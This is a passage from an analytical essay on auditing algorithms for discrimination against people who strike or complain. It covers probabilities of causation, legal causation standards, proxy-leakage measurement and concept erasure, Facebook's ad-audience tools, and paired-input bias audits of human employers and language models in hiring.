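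These theories are hard to apply to models with many inputs, because the number of combinations an exact search has to try grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In a benchmark by Urbaniak and colleagues with a one-hour time limit, exact search failed at 17 variables, while their sampling method identified causes correctly 85 per cent of the time with 89 variables. The sampling method requires a causal model, and the analyst chooses how to weight the combinations. Urbaniak and colleagues also warn that SHAP, a popular tool for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs, splits the responsibility for Alice's rejection about evenly between her sex and her credit.

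### The chance that the strike made the difference

Suppose an auditor has only totals, which show that the platform refused 300 of 1,000 strikers and 180 of 1,000 riders who worked. If the groups are comparable enough that the platform would also have refused 180 of the strikers had they worked, the average effect of striking is a 12 percentage point increase in the refusal rate.

A striker who sues needs a different figure, the probability of necessity. This is the chance that a person who did the act and suffered the result would have escaped the result without the act. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far group data can narrow it down. Let r₁ be the refusal rate with the strike and r₀ the rate without it. If nothing confounds the comparison:

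max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

With rates of 0.30 and 0.18, the lower limit is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 and the upper limit is 0.30/0.30 = 1.

Counting riders gives the same answer. Had they not struck, 180 of the 1,000 strikers would have lost early booking anyway. At most, all 180 are among the 300 who were refused it, so striking harmed at least 120. But all 180 could instead be among the 700 who kept early booking, if striking kept them from losing it, and then striking harmed all 300. If striking never helps anyone, the number harmed is exactly 120 and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.4.

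If the strike caused 120 of the 300 refusals, the probability that it caused any particular one is 40%, so no individual striker can show from these figures that the strike more likely than not caused the refusal. A court would make fewer mistakes by rejecting all 300 claims than by accepting them all (120 rather than 180), but the platform would then pay nothing for 120 real injuries. A claim on behalf of the whole group, like the one the unions brought in Bologna, doesn't need to identify which strikers were among the 120.

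American courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and medical devices. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a 2004 case in which a federal court in California required proof that breast implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. Under a similar rule, the strikers would have to show at least 360 refusals, twice the other riders' 180.

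Tian and Pearl point out that a doubling rule is conservative. More than double the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the increase is smaller. If the strike prevented 31 refusals, it must have caused 151 to produce the same totals, and the probability of necessity would be just over one half. A platform that proved its model had helped some strikers would therefore strengthen the claims of the strikers it refused.

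An average effect can badly understate the strength of an individual's claim. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, 16 in 1,000 people die with a drug in an experiment, and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Outside the experiment, two of the 1,000 people who choose the drug die, as do 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it. At the experimental rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 who died after avoiding it already account for all those deaths, so the drug must have killed both of the people who died after choosing it. The probability of necessity is therefore 100 per cent, compared with an estimate of 12.5 per cent from the experiment alone.

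### Finding the 120

The platform's formula can produce exactly the totals in the strike example. Suppose the strike adds two late cancellations to every striker's record, and the strikers' ordinary records are as follows.

| Ordinary late cancellations | Strikers | Refused with strike cancellations counted | Refused after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, like Cleo | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2, like Ana | 120 | 120 | 0 |
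| 3 or more, like Ben | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 180 |

An auditor can identify the 120 people by removing the two strike cancellations from each record and rerunning the formula. The probability of necessity is one for riders like Ana and zero for riders like Ben, and 0.4 was only the average. The auditor can also see from the formula that extra cancellations never help a rider, but would have to assume this if they had only the totals.

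Less complete information can also narrow the limits on the probability of causation. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrows them using other measured facts about the people in a study, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

This extra information can matter more than the legal standard. The next table assumes that striking never helps anyone, that each law protects the strike, and that a court has no other evidence.

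| Standard | Decided on the totals | Decided on the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | All 300 lose | 120 win |
| Motivating factor, with a same-action defence by a preponderance | All 300 lose | 120 win |
| Contributing factor in the NESS sense, with a clear and convincing defence | All 300 win | 120 win |
| Contributing factor as the Second Circuit reads it, with the same defence | All 300 lose | 120 win |

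On the totals alone, there is a 40 per cent chance that the strike made the difference for a given striker and a 60 per cent chance that the platform would have refused them anyway. These are the same odds as in the jury example from *Murray*. Under the Second Circuit's reading, every striker therefore fails at the first step. Under the NESS test, every striker passes that step because the strike contributed to all 300 refusals, and 60 per cent is too low for the platform to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. With the rerun, all four standards pick out the same 120 people.

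The rerun still assumes that riders would have worked their booked shifts if they had not gone on strike. Suppose instead that each rider had a one-in-ten chance of cancelling each of two strike-day shifts for some ordinary reason. Ana, who had one other cancellation, would have lost early booking only if she had cancelled both. If the two chances are independent, the probability that the strike was necessary for her refusal is 99 per cent. For a rider with two other cancellations, one more would have been enough, so the probability falls to 81 per cent.

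Auditors can also compare a complainant with groups of similar people. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives the example of a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a bank balance of 7,048. A causal model predicts that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The test compares the bank's decisions on women like her with its decisions on men like her male counterfactual, and puts a confidence interval around the difference. It sometimes finds discrimination even when the woman and her counterfactual would get the same decision.

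That finding would not prove a but-for claim. Suppose a striker has three ordinary cancellations, and the platform would refuse him with or without the strike. The platform also refuses all strikers with records similar to his, who have four to six cancellations in total. But some people with records similar to the one he would have had without the strike have only two cancellations, and they book first. Comparing these groups suggests that the strike harmed him, when it harmed only others with similar records. Such a test is more useful when an auditor is unsure what someone's inputs would have been.

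### When the average effect is zero

Suppose the platform tries to correct for the strike by deducting two cancellations from every striker's total. This correction is right on average, but half the strikers had four shifts booked during the strike and the other half had none. A rider with one ordinary cancellation and four from the strike is left with three, and loses early booking because of the strike. A rider with three ordinary cancellations and none from the strike is left with one, and gains early booking.

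Among the 1,000 strikers, 120 have one or two ordinary cancellations. If half of them had four shifts booked, the strike harms 60 people. Suppose another 120 have three or four ordinary cancellations, and half of them had nothing booked. The strike then helps 60 people. The platform refuses 180 strikers, as many as it would have refused without the strike, so the average effect is zero. The probability of necessity is one third, because the strike caused 60 of the 180 refusals, but the totals alone are consistent with any value from zero to one.

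An average causal effect of zero does not rule out discrimination if exercising a right helps some people and harms others, because the effects can cancel out. The 60 riders who lost early booking each have a but-for claim, whatever the average effect. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) states that a zero causal effect indicates an absence of discrimination, which is true of an effect on one person, or of an average when exercising the right can never help anyone.

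American discrimination law does not let an employer offset harm to some people by favouring others. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often than white candidates, then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the promotion figures were no defence to claims by Black candidates who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals. An audit should therefore count the people a model harms separately from those it helps.

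### Whether counterfactual tests capture the law

Many legal scholars reject the but-for test as a complete account of causation. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2024) calls the test inadequate and argues for NESS. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do so once they know about it. Wright advocates NESS himself, so his report may be biased, but *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) also described the approach as the most influential recent work on causation in the law.

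Wright opposes counterfactual analysis in general and doubts that models like Pearl's can capture causation. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, replies that the two approaches are compatible. The equations in a causal model can serve as Wright's causal laws, and Beckers uses them to formalize the NESS test. He then adds a weak requirement that the cause make a difference, as a compromise between the two approaches.

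According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), British and EU courts often ask whether treatment would have occurred but for a protected characteristic, but they have never held that the answer settles whether the treatment was "because of" that characteristic. In *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had been a man. The tribunal found that he dismissed her because the relationship had broken down, and that her sex was only part of the background.

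The same distinction applies to retaliation, as in the *Khan* case about a police sergeant's reference. In a later case described in Employment Cases Update's *Greater Manchester Police v Bailey [2017] EWCA Civ 425* (2017), the police ended a secondment that a man had received as part of settling a discrimination claim. He would not have had the secondment without the claim, but the Court of Appeal held that this link did not show that the police had ended it because of the claim. According to *James, Nagarajan, and Evidence of Discrimination; CCGMP v Bailey*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers Parklane Plowden, the court looks for the "reason why" and, unless the treatment is inherently discriminatory, examines the decision maker's mental processes. The but-for test can also miss victimisation, because a claim can significantly influence a decision without changing the result.

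Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that direct discrimination means treating someone adversely while regarding a protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A model that has a column for complaints and gives it a negative weight comes close to this, but a formula that only counts cancellations can hardly be said to regard a complaint as anything. Because a model has no mental processes to examine, Weerts and colleagues concentrate on inherently discriminatory criteria, which do not require a court to look for a state of mind.

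Causal methods can represent much of the legal distinction between the reason for a decision and its background. Suppose the platform moves a rider to another district after she complains about a dispatcher, and months later closes that district because of low demand. She loses her shifts, which she would have kept if she had never complained. An auditor can treat the path through the transfer as permitted and test whether the complaint contributed to the loss in any other way. Which paths count as background is still a legal question, and a tribunal might not count the transfer if the platform had chosen that district because it expected to close it.

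Weerts and colleagues accept that the but-for test matches the outcome of the vast majority of direct discrimination cases, but they think the exceptions rule out a definitive mathematical test. Sargeant and Magnusson are more willing to formalize the law around a but-for question, but they also warn that legal causation is looser than the causal effects studied in machine learning.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection to changing a person's race or sex while leaving everything else the same. They argue that a properly specified causal model changes the rest of the record too, as theirs changes the woman's salary. But nobody can check such a model's prediction of what she would have earned as a man.

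## Proxy leakage: what can be inferred and what is used

An auditor could rerun the platform's formula without the strike because she knew what the strike had changed. But a model with hundreds of inputs may carry information about a strike in places nobody thought to check. The auditor then has to measure leakage, which is how well someone could infer the act from the model's inputs, internal representation or outputs. She also has to measure proxy use, which is leakage that changes the decision, because a model can leak a great deal without any proxy use.

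### Two models with the same inputs

Suppose the platform has corrected its count, so that the model receives only ordinary late cancellations, O. The model also receives the location flag, F, which marks nine in ten strikers and one in ten of the riders who worked. Half the riders went on strike. Compare two formulas:

Model 1: 100 − 5O + 0 × F

Model 2: 100 − 5O − 8F

Whichever model the platform uses, anyone with the inputs can guess from the flag who went on strike and be right nine times in ten. Under Model 1, Ana scores 95 with or without the flag. Under Model 2, the flag lowers her score to 87 and she loses early booking. A flagged rider who worked through the strike and had one ordinary cancellation also loses early booking.

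The outputs differ too. Strikers and other riders have similar ordinary records, so Model 1's scores can't be used to infer who went on strike. Under Model 2, only flagged riders can score 87, and nine in ten flagged riders are strikers.

### Predicting the act from the inputs

The most direct way to measure leakage is to try to predict from the model's other inputs whether a person exercised the right. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach to check a secret algorithm with access only to its data. A classifier is trained to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. If it can't, no algorithm that uses only those inputs can treat the two groups very differently.

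Bob measures success by the balanced error rate, the average of his error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would reward him for always guessing the larger group. The location flag misclassifies 10 per cent of strikers and 10 per cent of other riders, so its balanced error rate is 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

Feldman and colleagues connect this measure to the 80 per cent rule, under which American employment regulators become suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Suppose 40 per cent of strikers and 50 per cent of other riders book first, which is right at the limit. Someone who guesses that every refused rider went on strike and every other rider worked is wrong about 40 per cent of strikers and 50 per cent of the others, a balanced error of 45 per cent. In general, the balanced error at the limit is 1/2 −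 β/8, where β is the share of strikers who book first. So if the best predictor of who went on strike has a balanced error above 45 per cent, the platform cannot breach the rule while letting at least 40 per cent of strikers book first.

The guarantee weakens when the platform selects few people. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a decision can have a balanced error as close to 50 per cent as you like and still fail the 80 per cent rule. If the platform gave early booking to 1 per cent of the riders who worked and to no strikers, the balanced error would be 49.5 per cent.

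Bob may also fail to predict the act only because his classifier is weak. Because he never sees the formula, his test gives the same result for Model 1 and Model 2.

### Testing for use

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) counts something as proxy use only if it is both associated with the protected attribute and able to change the output. The paper's program splits a model into its intermediate calculations, which may each involve one or more inputs, and measures both properties for each calculation.

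For a calculation X and a protected attribute Z, the association is:

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. To measure influence, the program replaces a person's value of X with a randomly chosen person's, keeps everything else the same, and records how often the decision changes.

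In Model 2, the flag makes a difference only to riders with one or two ordinary cancellations. If these riders make up 12 per cent of all riders, the same share as among the 1,000 strikers in the earlier example, and a random swap changes the flag half the time, the flag's influence is 0.06.

| Measure for the location flag | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced error in predicting the strike | 10% | 10% |
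| Association with the strike | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Influence on early booking | 0 | 0.06 |

The auditor sets a threshold for each property, and the program lists every calculation that exceeds both thresholds. A person then decides whether each one is acceptable, for example because the business needs it. Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from a dataset of about 48,000 people, with gender removed. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which mostly reveals gender because the answers include "husband" and "wife".

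Inspecting the model can reveal proxy use that can't be detected from outcomes alone. Suppose half of the flagged riders and half of the others want early shifts. The platform offers early booking to unflagged riders who want it and to flagged riders who don't. Half of each group gets the offer, so you can't infer who went on strike from the offers, but no flagged rider who wants an early shift can get one. Datta and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank hides its use of race by offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept them.

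The test depends on how the programmer wrote the model. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements, so they work from the program text. Two programs that always give the same answers can therefore get different test results, and a dishonest builder could exploit this. The method can also miss many weak proxies that matter only together, and it was impractical for deep neural networks.

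It doesn't distinguish a proxy from a trace, either, so it would flag the platform's original count of late cancellations. To fix an offending calculation, Datta and colleagues propose replacing all or part of it with a constant. Replacing the whole count would discard riders' ordinary cancellations too.

### Probing a network and erasing what the probe finds

A neural network converts its inputs into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, before it produces a score. To test whether those numbers reveal who joined the strike, an auditor runs the network on riders whose participation she knows and saves the numbers for each rider. She trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the numbers whether a rider joined the strike, and then tests it on other riders.

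Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen striker higher than a randomly chosen rider who worked, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, the auditor can remove the information and check whether the decisions change. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", presents a widely used removal method. The method relies on a theorem about linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess exactly when the two groups have the same average for every number.

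LEACE equalizes the groups' averages by rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction, removing the direction along which the averages differ, and then undoing the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalize the averages, this one changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance.

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose one number is 0 for every rider who worked, −2 for half the strikers and 2 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe fails, but anyone who checks whether the number is 0 can identify every striker.

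A change in decisions after the erasure is also hard to interpret. If strikers had more ordinary cancellations than other riders, erasing the strike would remove some of the information about those cancellations too, so scores could change even if the network had never used the strike.

### *Erasing the Wrong Thing*

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examines this problem in medical images. In its hypothetical scenario, a hospital shares the internal representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. The data were 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without a tube.

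There are therefore two ways to guess whether a patient has a tube. The first, which the paper calls imputation, uses only the diagnosis, since tubes are more common with some diagnoses than with others. The second, conditional leakage, uses whatever the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Imputation is unavoidable once the diagnosis is shared, so only conditional leakage is a fault in the release.

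A common audit runs LEACE, trains a linear probe on the same data and reports that the probe does no better than chance. He et al. point out that this result is guaranteed. LEACE makes the group averages equal on those data, so the best linear probe gives everyone the same score. Every comparison is then a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 however much the representation still reveals.

They also prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are related, no release that keeps a linear signal of the diagnosis can hide the tube from linear predictors both overall and within each diagnosis. For example, a score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Shifting scores to make these averages equal means lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 relative to patients without one. Among patients with the same diagnosis,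 those with a tube then score 0.77 lower, which reveals the tube.

The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The last column is for the paper's own method, which equalizes the averages within each diagnosis.

| Task | Original | After LEACE | After erasing within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the tube for any patient | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
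| Detect collapsed lung with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect collapsed lung with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the representation still predicted the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor who compared only the overall figures would miss this, because the representation's AUROC was 0.804 and the diagnosis alone gave 0.886. LEACE had mostly removed information that the diagnosis would have revealed anyway, and had made the diagnosis much harder for linear models to predict.

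Erasing within each diagnosis restored most of the linear model's accuracy and left conditional leakage about the same. Neither method stopped nonlinear predictors. A third method, proposed specifically for protecting chest X-rays, increased leakage within diagnoses, raising a small neural network's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, using four networks and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, the linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair. On new photographs, nonlinear predictors averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the network. Erasing within groups helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly related, and its advantage across all 85 pairs did not pass the paper's corrected significance test.

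They recommend that an audit use nonlinear predictors, report results within each group as well as overall, and state how much the permitted information reveals by itself. Anyone planning to erase an attribute should first estimate how much accuracy will be lost, match the erasure to the task, and not assume that a guarantee against linear predictors covers other predictors. For the delivery platform, this means testing whether the model's representation reveals which riders joined the strike when their ordinary records are the same.

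The medical result comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes. Each test group had only 34 images that showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the figures for that combination are uncertain. An auditor testing whether a model penalizes protected acts would often have even fewer cases.

### Proving a leak by logic

A probe can only estimate what someone could infer. *Beyond Verification* (Sonna, Grastien and Benn, 2025) instead uses logic to prove whether a decision lets observers deduce a secret with certainty. In its example, a university pays a supplement to any tutor who is ill, and to tutors who are PhD students and have either experience or extra hours. Observers know each tutor's experience and student status, but not their hours or health. If a tutor who isn't a PhD student gets the supplement, observers can deduce that the tutor is ill. They can't deduce this about an ill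 PhD student without experience, because a healthy one who worked extra hours would also have been paid.

By this definition, a decision leaks if the secret fact must be true of everyone with the same visible facts and the same result. The algorithm looks for a minimal set of facts that guarantees the result, fits what observers can see and leaves out the secret fact. If it finds one, that explanation protects everyone it covers, and the algorithm moves on to the remaining people. It stops when it has covered everyone or finds someone whom no such explanation protects.

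Sonna and colleagues tested three models on a German credit dataset, treating the fact that a loan was not for a car as the secret. They proved that a linear classifier leaked this secret and that a neural network and a logistic regression did not. Each check took less than ten seconds, though the time can grow exponentially with the number of visible facts.

A leak of this kind proves that the secret changed the person's result, since otherwise someone identical except for the secret would have received the same decision. But the absence of a leak doesn't prove that the secret had no effect. The PhD student without experience might have worked no extra hours and been paid only because of illness, and observers still couldn't tell. The definition also ignores probability, so a decision that makes an observer 99 per cent sure of the secret counts as safe. And the method assumes that all inputs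 are independent, which excludes proxies.

### Facebook's audiences without age or gender

Facebook provided an early large-scale test of whether removing inputs prevents proxy use. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. To settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to change the tool for housing, credit and job ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not use profile fields such as age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or zip code.

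Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people with a known gender, age, race or party, gave the same lists to both tools and ran the same ads. When the list was of women, the ad reached an audience that was 96.1 per cent female with the old tool and 91.2 per cent female with the new one. When the list was of men, both audiences were more than 95 per cent male.

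Facebook did not report the race of audience members, so the researchers estimated how many voters of known race each audience contained. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters in North Carolina included about 62 per cent of a large list of Black voters and 12 per cent of a similar list of white voters. The old tool's figures were 61 and 16 per cent. But over 20 repetitions with different lists, the new tool was slightly less skewed. Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so the overall racial make-up is unknown.

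The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people like its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. Their job ad went to an audience that was 88 per cent male, compared with 54 per cent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not think Facebook had broken the settlement. The tool matched people on their online behaviour, which was enough to reproduce the skew. Some of the skew came from a separate system that chose which members of an audience saw an ad. When the researchers advertised to the audience built from random numbers, 72 per cent of the people who saw ads for supermarket jobs were women, and 66 per cent of those who saw ads for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

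The tool, Special Ad Audiences, no longer exists. Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to retire it by the end of 2022 when it settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department that June. Meta also agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. It began using that system in January 2023. The system depends on measuring the same characteristics that a 2019 settlement was meant to keep out of the process.

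### Why acts are harder to audit than race or sex

Sapiezynski and colleagues could download gender data for thousands of voters. No public register lists people who have complained about their employer, and even a large company may have only a few dozen such employees.

Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 riders have complained of discrimination. An auditor builds a predictor that correctly identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other riders.

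| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complained | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Did not complain | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The inputs leak substantial information about which riders complained. The predictor's balanced error is 11 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged riders who had complained, is only 29 per cent, but that is 29 times the rate among all riders. Its accuracy of 97.8 per cent is a poor measure of leakage because only 1 per cent of riders complained, so predicting "no complaint" for everybody would be right 99 per cent of the time.

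If a model took ten points from every flagged rider, seven in ten of those it penalized would be people who had never complained. Complainants would still lose eight points on average, compared with 0.2 for everyone else. The penalty can therefore be serious even when precision is low, and high accuracy isn't enough to establish leakage.

Rarity also lowers some measures of association. By the formula Datta and colleagues use, the association between this flag and complaining is about 0.16. If half the riders had complained and the flag had the same error rates, the association would be 0.38. An auditor who reused a threshold chosen for proxies for sex could therefore miss an equally informative proxy for complaints.

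The estimates are also rough because there are few complainants. A random sample of 1,000 riders would contain about ten. If the predictor identified eight of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 44 to 97 per cent.

Missing labels cause a different error. Suppose the platform recorded only 40 of the 100 complaints because riders made the other 60 aloud to a dispatcher. If the predictor caught the same share of both kinds, 48 of its correct guesses would look like false alarms, and its measured precision would fall from 29 to 12 per cent. The balanced error would hardly change. But spoken complaints may leave different signs in the data from written ones, and the auditor could not measure how well the inputs reveal the spoken ones.

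Datta and colleagues suggest that an auditor who lacks labels may need to infer them, and argue that this is justified if the purpose is to prevent misuse. The argument is weaker for protected acts, because inferring the labels could produce a list of probable complainants, which a hostile manager would want. A European platform would also have to ensure that its audit didn't break the ban on predicting who will strike.

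*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes protocols that use encryption to check a model's fairness without requiring people to disclose their sensitive data or the company to disclose its model. A union could use a similar protocol to test the platform's scores against the union's list of strikers. The published result could still expose people if the group were very small, such as when only two riders in a district had complained.

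Finally, acts are recent. An auditor studying race can pool several years of decisions because a person's race stays the same across the records, but a rider who complained in May belongs in the comparison group until May, and the auditor needs the inputs as they stood at each later decision. Patterns from one event also may not carry over to the next. A probe trained on a Saturday strike in the city centre might rely on location and fail completely when riders in the suburbs strike on a Tuesday, even though other inputs reveal the second strike just as clearly.

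### Whether a model may leak anything at all

Almost every input carries some information about almost every protected act. Riders who are unhappy with their pay may cancel more often and also be more likely to strike, in which case even a perfectly corrected count of ordinary cancellations leaks information about striking. A rule against all leakage would therefore forbid the platform to consider reliability. Datta and colleagues expect that any protected attribute could be predicted from enough inputs, and that banning every such set of inputs would rule out most learned models. They therefore measure association in both directions. A full postcode may predict race without race predicting the postcode, so they count only the part of the calculation that corresponds to race.

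Fagan considers three legal rules for proxies in general. The first bans them. The second requires the model with the least total proxy power among those that predict equally well. The third sets a cap, which lawmakers could adjust as they learn more. Fagan favours the second rule, with caps to settle cases where the models' accuracy differs slightly. The second rule would be easy to apply to Model 1, because the platform can delete a flag with no weight without losing accuracy.

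Deleting the flag is worthwhile even though it doesn't change current scores. Retraining on biased ratings could turn Model 1 into Model 2, and a manager with access to the inputs could use the flag without any model. These are good reasons to limit leakage, but neither requires eliminating it.

A cap on average proxy power suits retaliation law less well. If 1 per cent of riders complain and each loses ten points, the average loss over all riders is a tenth of a point. That would pass almost any cap, yet each rider who complained could lose early booking. For protected acts, leakage is more useful for deciding where to look. The auditor would list the inputs and internal calculations that reveal the act, delete those that add no accuracy, and test whether the rest change decisions about people who did it.

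## Paired-input tests of models that judge people

Once an auditor knows which inputs reveal a protected act, she can run paired-input tests, changing only that fact and comparing the decisions. One pair is enough for the platform's original formula, because it always gives Ana a score of 85 with her two strike cancellations and 95 without them.

When an employer gives a language model a whole job application and asks whether to interview the applicant, the answer may depend on the wording, the rest of the application or chance. Researchers therefore run hundreds or thousands of pairs of applications that differ in one fact, and count how often that difference changes the answer. They took the method from economists, who send fictitious applications to real employers.

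### Fictitious applicants who belong to a union

In *Hiring Discrimination against Pro-Union Applicants*, Baert and Omey used the method to study union membership. Between October 2013 and March 2014, they sent two applications to each of 280 vacancies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Both applicants were single men with two years of relevant experience. Under "other activities", one listed membership of a trade union's youth wing and the other listed a drama club, so that both seemed socially engaged. The researchers alternated which résumé mentioned the union, in case employers preferred one layout.

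| Employer's response | Vacancies |
|---|---|
| Invited neither applicant to an interview | 222 |
| Invited both | 33 |
| Invited only the drama club member | 18 |
| Invited only the union member | 7 |

The union members received 40 invitations, 22 per cent fewer than the 51 the drama club members received. The evidence of a preference comes from the 25 employers who invited only one applicant. Of these, 18 chose the drama club member and 7 chose the union member. If they had been equally likely to choose either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Sending both applications to the same employer made the test much more sensitive. With two separate groups of 280 employers, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 51 to 40 about one time in five.

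The result was weaker when Baert and Omey counted every positive reply, including requests for more information. The totals were then 86 and 80, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat* (Nüß, 2023) reports a much larger experiment in Germany, which sent pairs of applications to 4,357 firms. Employers invited 34.0 per cent of the applicants who listed a union membership and 40.3 per cent of those who did not. Nüß also found weak evidence that the penalty was larger in sectors that had an intense strike.

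An American experiment, *Blacklist or Short List* (Kreisberg and Wilmers, 2022), found no difference for entry-level jobs. Kreisberg and Wilmers suggest that American unions may have become too weak for employers to bother screening out their supporters. But the experiment was also small, with 1,025 applications according to Nüß. If half mentioned a union and one in five received a callback, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. A penalty proportional to the German one would be about three points, so the experiment could have missed it.

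### Audits of race and sex

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied paired-input tests to language models that assessed applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* explains that a common audit measure, the ratio of two groups' selection rates, had been too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

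The largest of the recent audits described here is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). It gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model received four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total, and was instructed to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

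GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The reversal rests on a single model from 2023, although An, Acquaye and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, also found that earlier models often favoured white applicants when writing acceptance and rejection emails. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about the same as the gap among human employers. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by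 2.1 percentage points. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap varied widely between companies. An average across employers therefore can't show that any particular employer treats applicants equally, and the same is true of an average across models.

The average gap can also understate how often the name changes the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by three points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 15 per cent of pairs, sometimes favouring one name and sometimes the other. The steadiest of the later models gave different answers in about 2 per cent of pairs. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, because a model might also answer differently for two white names. An auditor can check this by adding pairs of names from the same group.

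*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied applicants' gender, race, age, citizenship and education. Each had two options, which gives 32 possible applicants, or 16 pairs that differ only in a given characteristic. Eighteen models rated every applicant from 0 to 100, ten times each for a loan, a job and a flat, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

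White men without degrees had the lowest average score in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest. In hiring, the averages were 92.71 and 96.37. These two groups differ in race, gender and education, and the degree accounts for more than half of the gap. On average, having a degree added 2.13 points, being Black rather than white added 1.14, and being a woman added 0.37. An employer may often consider a degree, so the separate figures for race and gender are better evidence of discrimination than the overall gap.

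It is also unclear how many people would lose an interview, because that depends on the threshold, as it did with the riders. If the employer interviewed everyone who scored above 80, a difference between 93 and 96 might not matter.

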